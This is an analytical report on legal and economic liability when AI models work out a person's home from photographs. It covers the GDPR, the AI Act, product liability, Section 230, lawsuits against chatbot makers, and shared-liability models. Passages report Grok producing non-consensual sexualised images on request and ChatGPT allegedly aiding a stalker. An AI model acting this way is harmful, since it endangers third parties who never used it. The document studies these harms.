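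According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is reasonable if the proprietary models answer dangerous questions, but if they refuse, a slightly weaker model that answers adds more risk than the scores suggest.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases removes 5% of whatever benefit refusals still have. Together they remove about 40% of the original benefit, yet every publisher can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. It would be fairer to compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, than with whatever was available just before it.

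Few publishers have the figures to support either side. Most evaluations don't systematically compare a new model with existing alternatives, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

The benefits of openness are easier to see. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models, for which there is little commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. Open models are also cheaper, and they let people work on sensitive material without sending it to a company. A refuge could use one to check residents' photographs for location clues before anyone posts them.

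Much of the research on protecting locations also depends on open weights. GeoShield uses public models to calculate its changes to a picture, and Chen and colleagues could correct over-disclosure only because they could read and alter a model's internal numbers. If publishers stopped releasing weights, only the companies that own the models could do this work.

A cassava model can help a farmer without recognising balconies, which is a good reason to build small models with one purpose, and perhaps to use narrow filters. But a general model's uses are hard to separate, and withholding one only because it can locate photographs would usually do more harm than good. In the example, withholding it would prevent at most $840,000 of harm, and only if no comparable model was available. If a million people would have used the model, an average loss of more than 84 cents each would outweigh that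 benefit.

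## What duties does the law place on each party now?

Legislators wrote most of the laws that apply to the balcony picture with other problems in mind, such as stalking, computerised records, faulty goods and defamatory posts. Lawyers therefore have to interpret them broadly to cover an address that a model deduced. Several of the European rules changed in 2026, and one of the most important, on product liability, starts to apply in the European Union on 9 December.

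### The former partner

Criminal law puts the clearest duty on the user who searches for someone's location. The US federal stalking statute covers anyone who uses an online service to harass, intimidate or injure a person, or to watch them with that aim. The conduct must include at least two acts, and it must either put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury or be likely to cause them substantial emotional distress. The law of England and Wales also requires conduct on at least two occasions, and lists spying on someone and monitoring their internet use as examples of stalking. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make cyberstalking a crime by June 2027, but only where the surveillance is repeated or continuous.

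A man who asks a chatbot once where a woman's sunset picture was taken would probably break none of these laws, whatever he intends. If he uploads her pictures for a week and then waits outside her building, he could break all of them, but by then he has found her. A restraining order that forbids him to look for her can help earlier, though the police would still have to learn about the search.

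Laws against doxxing, or publishing someone's private details to harm them, don't fit the former partner well either, because he keeps the address to himself. California makes it a crime to distribute such details electronically to put a person in fear, and Illinois lets victims sue. These laws fit the people who shared the Tea maps much better.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in similar form after Brexit, exempts a private person's "purely personal or household" activities. The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. The court denied it in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. The former partner would argue that he publishes nothing and films nobody. The woman could reply that hunting for another person's home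 goes well beyond his own household. If she won, he would be a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and he would have no lawful ground for processing her data.

The EU's AI Act exempts him more clearly. Its duties on deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system, don't apply to personal, non-professional use. A private detective who ran the same search for a client would fall under both laws.

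### The woman and her friends

The woman has no legal duty to hide where she lives. Many US states run address confidentiality programmes, which give people in her position a substitute address for official records. These programmes bind public agencies, so they keep her new address out of some registers, but they don't stop anyone from using the skyline in a photo to work it out.

In Europe, the friend who photographs her at dinner may have a duty if he posts the picture publicly. The ruling about the Swedish volunteer suggests that the household exemption wouldn't cover him, so he would need a lawful ground for publishing the picture, and she could ask him to erase it. Oddly, the law covers this friend, who meant no harm, more plainly than the man who is looking for her. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a photograph of a private dinner, so the rule mostly gives her an argument to use with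 the friend or the platform.

### The platform

Under the GDPR, a company's default settings must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without some action by the person concerned. A platform that passed on hidden coordinates would struggle to meet this requirement, since most posters never chose to publish them. The tower and the hills are different, because the woman chose to post the view.

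In December 2025 the Court of Justice extended websites' duties in a case about Russmedia, which ran a Romanian classified advertising site. Someone had posted a false advertisement there offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the site was a controller alongside the person who posted the advertisement, and that it had to check for sensitive data before publication. Courts might extend this ruling to social networks. But the duty to check applies to the GDPR's sensitive categories, such as health and sex life, which don't include home addresses.

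The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess "systemic risks" from the design of their services and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Villanueva, 2026, *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*). A default that exposed coordinates, or an assistant that told strangers where people live, could count as such a risk, but one revealing balcony picture probably could not. Villanueva notes that it is often unclear when a harm becomes systemic or how to measure it.

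Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that amounts to stalking or harassment. A picture of a sunset is legal, so platforms don't have to remove it. Ofcom, the regulator, addresses location exposure more directly in its 2025 guidance on the safety of women and girls. The guidance recommends removing geolocation by default and giving users more control over who sees their old posts, but platforms don't have to follow it.

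American platforms have a defence that European ones lack. The Congressional Research Service explains that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If the woman sued a platform for showing her picture to her former partner, the platform would argue that Section 230 protects it because she provided the picture.

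Section 230 can protect a platform even against a claim that its design was defective. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that it barred Matthew Herrick's claim against the dating app Grindr. Herrick's former boyfriend had set up false profiles in his name and sent about 1,100 men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app's design was defective, partly because it had no adequate way to block the impostor.

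More recent plaintiffs have done better by attacking a platform's own design. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts refused to let Meta use Section 230 against claims that Instagram's features harm children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also made it harder for companies to delay such cases when it held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that they can't immediately appeal a trial court's denial of this immunity. A platform that failed to strip coordinates might therefore have to defend that choice at trial, though a court could still decide that the coordinates were the user's own content.

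### Location data in American privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy statute like the GDPR. About 20 states have general privacy statutes of their own, and many treat precise location as sensitive. California's definition of precise location covers data from a device that places a person within a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). A circle that size, about one square kilometre, can contain thousands of city residents, so an answer that named the woman's building would be far more precise.

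But the definition seems to have been written for phone signals and GPS readings, and it probably does not cover a location inferred from roofs and hills. The usual exemption for public information is a bigger obstacle. In California it extends to information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public, so a company could argue that the law does not cover a public post at all. That argument would be weaker if the woman had shared the picture only with friends.

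California's attorney general narrowed the exemption somewhat in 2022, in an opinion on what companies must disclose to people who request their own data. Under the opinion, a company's inferences about a consumer count as personal information even when the company drew them from public sources. That could matter for a firm that builds profiles of named people, but it helps less against a chatbot that answers one question and keeps no profile. None of these statutes regulates the former partner, because they apply to businesses.

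The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair business practices. According to Villanueva, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test resembles the economic comparison described earlier. A woman can hardly avoid the injury if she doesn't know that someone is asking an AI about her picture. But the commission decides which cases to bring, and Villanueva reports that it set aside an earlier order because the order "unduly burdens AI innovation".

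### The developer of a hosted model under the GDPR

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the definition mentions location data. The information doesn't have to be true or come from the person it concerns. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that opinions and assessments about someone can be personal data, and in 2022 that details revealed only by inference can count as sensitive. If a model links the woman to an address, the address is personal data about her even if it is wrong.

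The case is harder when a man uploads the picture without naming anyone. The model then describes a place, and the developer could argue that it has no means of knowing who lives there. In September 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that coded information may be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on who can identify the person. The building's location could therefore be personal data for the man but not for the developer. This argument is weaker if he writes that his ex-girlfriend lives there, or if her face is in the picture.

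A user's household exemption, if one applies, doesn't cover the developer. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing. A developer's duties depend on its role. Developers generally accept that they are controllers for their consumer chatbots. When another business builds an app on the model, that business is the controller. The developer usually calls itself a processor, which handles data on the business's behalf and has fewer duties.

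A controller needs a lawful ground to process personal data, and for a stranger's address the only plausible one is usually "legitimate interests". This requires the company to weigh its own and its users' interests against the stranger's. Identifying the beach in a traveller's photo would easily pass this test, but identifying a private balcony might not. The company must also build data protection into the product's design, which gives a regulator a basis for demanding that a chatbot name only the city when a picture seems to show a home.

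The woman's rights are hard to use. She can object to the processing or ask for erasure, but she doesn't know which company received her picture, and the company may be unable to find it without knowing what she looks like or where she lives. If she learns what happened, she can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The Court of Justice has accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough distress for a claim.

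### What the AI Act and the Online Safety Act add

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which include the models behind the main chatbots. Providers must document these models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but none of these duties requires providers to stop a model from revealing an address.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's code of practice for these providers gives special attention to four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. Providers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, so a regulator could ask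 about location exposure. But a developer that follows the code has little reason to prioritize location exposure.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in summer 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay could affect some police tools but hardly matters for an ordinary chatbot, which isn't high-risk merely because it can work out where a picture was taken. Heuking (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed the same, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December, but they cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not the exposure of someone's address.

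An app's maker has few duties under the Act unless the app is high-risk. The maker must generally make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, but the former partner already knows that.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Ofcom has said that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with each other, searches several websites or can produce pornography. A chatbot that analysed the balcony picture without searching the web could fall outside that law. The government announced in early 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content, but an accurate description of where a picture was taken isn't illegal content.

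### Product liability from 9 December

The GDPR and the AI Act rely mainly on regulators for enforcement. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim against manufacturers without proving that anyone was careless. It counts software as a product. According to the preamble, this includes software people use over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers.

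The directive suits the woman's situation in several respects. Any injured person can claim, even if they never used the product. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and developers know that some people will ask where a picture was taken. The manufacturer can't limit its liability to her by contract, or reduce it because a third party, here the former partner, also caused the harm.

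The rules on evidence would help her too. If her claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, which could include the chat records. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. These rules help only if she knows which company to sue, and her claim may not be plausible if she merely suspects one of several chatbots.

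She would also have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It wouldn't be enough to show that another company's model would have refused, because under the directive a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective. The developer might argue that the address is information, which is not a product according to the preamble. She would reply that she is complaining about software that gives addresses to strangers, not about the address itself, which was accurate. No court has had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

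Even a strong claim covers only some of her losses. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover fear alone or the loss of a secret address. If she developed post-traumatic stress disorder, she could claim the resulting costs. If she stayed well but paid €5,000 to move again, she would probably have to rely on the GDPR or national law. The court may also reduce her compensation if she was at fault, so a company could try to blame her for not cropping the picture.

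The new rules apply only to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. They do not cover models already on sale, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, unless a later change is large enough for a court to treat the result as a new product.

Member states must also turn the directive into national law by 9 December (Covington, 2025), but according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only about a third had published draft bills by June. A directive doesn't by itself create claims between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, the woman might have to rely on the old law, under which it was disputed whether software is a product. The same question is unsettled in Great Britain under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

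The EU had also planned a directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so each country's law still governs ordinary negligence claims.

### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

In the United States, a developer might try to end a lawsuit early by claiming the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms. That immunity covers only information from another provider, and the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, thinks chatbot output isn't protected.

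Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that the protection extends to generative AI. It draws on rulings that protected neutral tools for recommending and arranging other people's posts. This argument would fit a chatbot that only repeated a property listing fairly well, since someone else wrote the listing, but it fits badly when the chatbot deduces an address from a tower and a line of hills. Neither the woman nor her former partner stated the address, so it is hard to name anyone other than the model's operator who provided it.

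Courts seem to be moving in that direction, although Villanueva finds no clear rule yet for platforms whose own chatbots answer questions about posts. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter describe a ruling in *Bouck*, a case about advertisements that scammers made with Meta's AI tools. The court found it plausible that text and images chosen entirely by the software were Meta's own creation. Techdirt's *Liability stories* covers a similar decision by a Munich court, which treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers.

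Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) observes that many of the first lawsuits over chatbots have been argued without Section 230, because the plaintiffs attack the product's design. But the defence may be returning. *CA AR117*, a resolution introduced in the California Assembly, complains that large technology companies have begun to claim Section 230 immunity for their chatbots, and that they use their terms of service to force disputes into private arbitration. The arbitration terms shouldn't bind the woman, because she never agreed to them.

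### Negligence claims against developers

If Section 230 did not bar her claim, the woman would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her. An American court has considered a similar case involving human investigators. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire paid Docusearch, an online investigation firm, to find out where Amy Boyer worked, then drove there and killed her. In 2003 the state's supreme court held that investigators must take reasonable care when they disclose a third person's information to a client, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

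A chatbot that finds a stranger's home does work similar to Docusearch's for less money. But a developer would point out that Docusearch was asked to find a named person, while the chatbot may have received only a picture of a sunset. The two cases are much more alike if the former partner names the woman or uploads a series of pictures of her.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers of general-purpose models. Many other scholars prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. In the balcony example, a court could consider the benefits to the traveller and the rescuer when deciding how cautious the model should have been. Under strict liability,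 a developer would have to pay for every exposure and might stop its model from locating anything.

Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law in two ways that could help the woman. Courts traditionally hesitate to compensate people for purely emotional or financial harm, which may be all she suffers if she moves before he arrives. Ramakrishnan would allow such claims when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. And if the model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, a jury could hear the case without further proof of what the developer did wrong. Knowingly helping a stalker find his victim might qualify, but answering an innocent-looking question about a sunset probably would not.

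Ramakrishnan is less confident about what lawsuits can achieve on their own. A developer that investigates a risk creates evidence that people can later use to sue it, so liability can discourage research and disclosure. For example, if a company measured how often its model finds private homes, future plaintiffs could use the results against it. He concludes that regulation before release is also urgently needed, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate their risks.

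The pending suit closest to the balcony story is *Doe v. OpenAI*, which a woman filed in California in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegations. Her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. OpenAI had deactivated his account over suspected weapons activity, but restored it the next day after a human review. She then reported him, and she says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further. She is suing for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The reported allegations don't include finding her home. If they are true, OpenAI also had far more warning about him than it would have about a man with one photograph.

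Two lawsuits over killings concern what AI developers owe to people harmed by someone else's use of their products. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported on a Connecticut man who killed his mother after long conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint calls her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT", and a woman whose photograph someone else uploads is in the same position. *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) covers a suit over the 2025 attack at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that argument in the shooting case, it will be very hard to hold a developer responsible for a brief answer about where a photograph was taken.

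OpenAI has also invoked freedom of speech as a defence, which the widow rejects, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that at least one court has suggested AI output may not be speech. If it is speech, an accurate address might receive more protection than a false one, even though it is more dangerous to the person who lives there.

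Courts have so far reached different results. According to Quinn Emanuel, a Florida court refused in 2025 to dismiss claims over a teenager's harmful conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, because the risks were plausibly foreseeable. The same month, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that its answers could be wrong. Such a warning wouldn't protect the woman on the balcony, because she is in danger only if the answer is right.

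### The publisher of an open-weight model

Most of these duties depend on receiving the picture, selling the product or being able to change it later. If the former partner runs an open-weight model on his laptop, the publisher doesn't receive the picture, sell him anything or have a way to change his copy. The publisher may be responsible under the GDPR for personal data it used in training, but the former partner alone decides to process the woman's picture. If the household exemption covers him, the GDPR doesn't apply to anyone for that search.

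The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties, but not from the rules on copyright and training summaries. The exemption disappears if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with seven billion parameters, like GeoVista, would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is many times more than developers normally use. The threshold therefore misses models small enough to run on a stalker's laptop. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model becomes its provider only if the retraining takes more than about a third of the original computing power. GeoVista's extra training, on some 14,000 examples, would use far less than that.

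The EU's new Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that posts a geolocation model would normally be exempt. A company like Moonshot is harder to classify, because it gives away the weights but sells access to the same model. Under the directive, a product can be commercial even if it is free of charge, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. A business that builds a paid tracing service on a free model can be liable for the model's defects even when the original publisher isn't.

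An American court could in principle find a publisher negligent for releasing a model without reasonable tests. A woman whose location a man found with AI would first have to prove which model he used, and the only record may be on his computer. She would then have to show that a more careful release would have made a difference, even though he could have downloaded another model. Sites that host weights would probably claim Section 230 immunity, arguing that other people uploaded the files.

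In February 2026 Privacy International found that responsibility diminishes along the chain from developer to user, especially for open models. The balcony example shows how this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The publisher releases a general model for free, a researcher trains it to read street scenes, a website hosts the result, and the former partner asks it one question at home. Each can point to someone else who had more control or a worse motive. The former partner is the only one with a bad motive, but may not have committed a crime yet.

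| Party | EU and UK | United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Stalking law; perhaps the GDPR | Federal and state stalking law; doxxing law if he publishes | One private search is probably legal |
| Poster or subject | None to hide her own address; a friend who posts publicly may be a controller | No general duty | Her own carelessness may reduce her compensation |
| Platform | GDPR defaults; Digital Services Act; Online Safety Act | State privacy laws; unfairness rules; some design claims | A lawful picture with visible clues; Section 230 |
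| Maker of an app built on a model | GDPR, usually as controller; product liability in the EU | Negligence and product liability; unfairness rules | It may not know whose home a picture shows |
| Developer of a hosted model | GDPR; in the EU, also the AI Act and, for new products, product liability | Negligence and product liability, largely untested for location | No specific duty to withhold a home address; proof of which model he used |
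| Publisher of open weights | GDPR for training data; reduced AI Act duties; product liability if commercial | Negligence, untested | No control over private use, and no records of it |
| Site that hosts weights | Must act on notices of illegal content | Few clear duties | A geolocation model is usually legal |

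## What happens when several parties share the duty?

Every precaution described so far sometimes fails, so lawmakers may want to place duties on several parties. The woman on the balcony would then be safer than if only one party acted. How much safer depends on whether the precautions fail against the same searchers and whether each party does less because others are also responsible.

### When precautions add up

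Residual harm is the expected harm left after the precautions in place have had their effect. If two precautions stop shares e₁ and e₂ of the attempts, and fail independently of each other, then

residual harm = P × L × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂)

where P × L is the expected harm without any precautions. Each further precaution adds another factor of the same kind. Two precautions that each stop half of the attempts leave a quarter of the harm, and three leave an eighth. The third works as well as the first but prevents only an eighth of the original harm, so a precaution that would be worth its cost alone may not be worth it once others have acted.

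Precautions often don't fail independently. Suppose half of the harm comes from determined searchers, who get past either of two precautions 90% of the time, and half from impulsive ones, who get past either 10% of the time. Each precaution alone stops half of the harm. But determined searchers get past both 81% of the time and impulsive ones 1% of the time, so 41% of the harm remains, instead of the 25% that would remain if the precautions failed independently. In the worst case, everyone who gets past the first precaution also gets past the second, which then adds nothing.

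If the former partner runs an open-weight model on his laptop, he avoids the developer's refusals, the app maker's filter and the review of his account all at once. Counting these as three independent precautions would greatly overstate her safety. Stripping metadata and cropping the image still work against him because they remove information before he receives the file. A second precaution therefore adds the most protection when it fails for a different reason than the first.

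One precaution can also weaken another. If the woman crops out the railing, a model that withholds the location of homes may no longer recognise the picture as one taken from a home, and may identify the exact tower. A notice that the platform has removed her location could also make her think the picture is safe to post.

### The example with several precautions in place

In the invented example of ten million photographs, stripping metadata prevents $1.5 million of the $5 million in expected harm. Refusals prevent 36% of the rest, or $1.26 million, after accounting for searchers who switch to an open-weight model. That leaves $2.24 million, or about 45 people harmed.

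If everyone who posts also spent 30 seconds checking each picture, the checks would cost $1.67 million and avert 20% of the remaining harm, or $448,000. Without the other precautions, the same checks would avert $1 million of harm, so the case for a general duty is even weaker when those precautions are in place.

As in the original example, though, a small group bears about half of the risk if 1% of posters run 100 times the risk of the others. Among 100 posters, the one at high risk then bears 100/199 of the total. If these high-risk people post as often as everyone else, checking their pictures costs about $17,000 and averts about $224,000 in harm.

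| Precaution added | Cost | Harm averted | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $5,000,000 |
| Stripping metadata | $1,000 | $1,500,000 | $3,500,000 |
| Refusals, after substitution | $25,000 | $1,260,000 | $2,240,000 |
| Care by the 1% at high risk | $17,000 | $224,000 | $2,016,000 |
| Care by everyone else | $1,650,000 | $224,000 | $1,792,000 |

Advice aimed at people at high risk can therefore be worth its cost even though a general duty is not. A domestic-violence charity could spend up to about $207,000 a year on reaching these people before the advice cost more than it saved if all of them followed it, or up to about $52,000 if only a quarter did.

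Correlated failure strengthens the case for such advice. In the earlier figures, refusals prevented 56% of the harm from impulsive searchers but only 11% of the harm from determined ones. If the determined searchers are the ones pursuing people at high risk, those people suffer about two thirds of the remaining harm, or $1.55 million. Determined searchers are probably also better at getting round a cropped picture. But even if care averted only 10% of the harm to this group instead of 20%, it would prevent $155,000 of harm at a cost of $17,000.

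### Why each party may do less

A developer might reasonably do less when platforms strip metadata and people are careful about what they post, because there is less harm left to prevent. It might also do less because others will share the liability for any harm, which is a worse reason.

Suppose refusals cost the developer $700,000 instead of $25,000. They would still prevent $1.26 million of harm, so they would be worth having, and a developer that had to pay for all of the harm would adopt them. If it split the cost of the harm equally with the platform, refusals would save it only $630,000, so it would not adopt them. At the original cost of $25,000, it would adopt them as long as it paid for more than about 2% of the harm. Sharing the cost of harm therefore mainly discourages expensive precautions.

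This weakening of incentives is called dilution. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) describes it as a main concern of research on harms with several causes. Lawmakers can respond in a few ways, all with drawbacks.

Under joint liability, a person whose location was exposed could claim the whole loss from any responsible company, so they would need to find only one that could pay. That company could then recover part of the money from the others. The GDPR works this way when several controllers are responsible for the same damage. But a company that expects to recover half of the money has only half as much incentive to prevent the exposure.

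Joint liability gives better incentives if only careless companies pay. If the platform has done its part and the developer has not, the developer pays all the damages, so it can't save money by relying on the platform. But a woman whose former partner finds her gets no compensation if every company took reasonable care. Li and colleagues expect such cases to become more common with AI, because the systems are partly autonomous and hard to understand.

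Fixed shares, such as half each, avoid arguments about who contributed most and let a company easily predict what it will owe. But each party still pays only part of the damages, so it has less incentive to prevent harm, and the shares may no longer suit the parties once a new model or tool appears. Making one party pay for everything gives that party the full incentive and leaves the others with none. This can still work if that party can make the others act. For example, a developer can require a filter in its contract with an app maker, but it has no contract with the publisher of an open-weight model.

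Another option is to charge each company for the full loss and give the state whatever exceeds the victim's compensation. Obidzinski and Oytana mention Shavell's proposal that damages for accidents involving driverless cars go to the state. Charging every company in full would prevent shared liability from weakening each one's incentive to prevent harm, but companies might withdraw useful services to avoid paying.

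Lawmakers can also require specific precautions so that sharing the duty doesn't weaken it. A platform that left coordinates in its files would then be breaking the law, whatever the developer did.

### What models of AI makers and users suggest

Economists have begun to study how AI makers and users should share liability. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a maker chooses how accurate its system will be. A user then buys a prediction, decides how much thought to add, and may harm a third party. If users judge the system's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes them liable for all of the harm. They will then pay less for a less accurate system, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even though victims can't sue the maker.

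If users overrate the system, the price no longer reflects the real risk, and users may think too little before they act. Shifting some liability to the maker can then improve both the system and the users' decisions, though not in every case.

The former partner fits this model badly. He doesn't expect to pay for the harm, and he would pay more for a system that finds the woman, so the developer earns more from the ability that endangers her. In the model, better predictions prevent harm, but a correct address endangers her more than a wrong one. The model also assumes that users can pay damages. Obidzinski and Oytana cite earlier work by Hay and Spier that comes closer to the balcony story. Hay and Spier found that when users can't pay, it may be best to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

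*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) examines who should pay when a system's false answer leads to harm. An operator who has to pay has good reason to check the answer. If the developer pays, the operator may use the system partly to shift the blame, and may check less. But users can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, so in the paper's model only the threat of liability makes the developer invest.

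De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operators should be liable only if liability makes them check and the checking matters a great deal. Once the technology is accurate enough without checks, the developer should be liable instead. They also consider a compromise in which the developer is liable unless the operator neglected a duty to check.

This liability model fits an investigation firm much better than a stalker. The firm can check an address before sending anyone there, which would protect people whom an AI model wrongly links to a photograph. It can also ask why a client wants the address, and it might ask less often if the developer always paid the damages. The liability model also implies that the best division of liability can change as the technology improves, which is a reason to review fixed shares regularly.

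### Britain's rule on payment fraud

Britain has tried splitting the duty into fixed shares on a large scale in its rule on scams that trick people into sending money to fraudsters. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Firms that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68% of customers' losses that year, while most other firms refunded 17%. The firm that held the fraudster's account generally paid nothing.

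Since October 2024, the victim's bank or payment firm has had to refund eligible losses of up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The receiving firm must cover half the cost. The refunding firm can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a claim if the customer was not careful enough. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it much harder for them to protect themselves.

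The receiving firm's position resembles a model developer's. Its customer is the wrongdoer and the victim is usually another firm's customer, so before the rule it had little financial reason to look for fraudsters among its account holders. The sending firm is more like the platform, because it serves the person at risk.

Frontier Economics found that scams in the first year were worth about 21% less than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. One firm outside the old voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

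This is good evidence that firms respond when they have to pay for harm they used to ignore, but it doesn't prove how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually bad figures one year also tend to have more ordinary figures the next, which could explain part of the pattern.

The rule did not seem to make customers careless. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) gives the same percentage for the 18 months to March 2026, during which victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost. Frontier Economics found that the refund rate rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. Its figure is probably lower than the PSR's because it counts more losses that the rule doesn't cover. The evidence about carelessness is weak, however, because only 24%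 of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, and people who don't know about a protection can't become careless because of it. Payment firms also told Frontier Economics that they found it hard to reject claims from customers they considered careless.

Some fraudsters may have moved to payments outside the rule. Losses from scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in such scams rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and compliance. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole increase in scams abroad, and also reduced the scams that victims have yet to report, the net effect is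 between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefit was probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

The rule also left out the online platforms and telecoms companies where many scams begin. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees thought these companies might be better placed to prevent fraud. The PSR agrees that they must help, and plans to publish data showing which platforms fraudsters use. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* lists a formal consultation on the rule for December 2026.

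The refund rule for bank scams would be hard to copy for location exposure. A bank transfer leaves a record of both firms, so it is clear who owes what, but someone whose location is exposed may not know which model was responsible. A refund also can't make an exposed address secret again, the way it can replace money lost to a scam.

The payment system is also more closed than the market for AI models. A domestic transfer has to pass through a firm that the rule covers, so a fraudster can avoid the rule only by persuading the victim to pay in some other way. The former partner can switch to an open-weight model without her cooperation. Pressure on hosted models might therefore drive a larger share of searchers to open-weight models than the share of fraudsters that the payment rule drove to other payment methods.

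### Grok and the sexualised images on X

Separate firms share the bill under the payment rule, but a dispute in early 2026 involved a platform and a model that belonged to one group. In late 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to undress or sexualise people in photographs. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations on X in which Grok generated images. About 3% produced an intimate image of someone who had not consented, and the targets included people who were not celebrities. Such images appeared throughout the period studied.

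X first stressed users' responsibility. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from early January in which X warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. But X controlled both the tool that made the pictures and the network that spread them, so it had far more power to stop the harm than a victim or the police.

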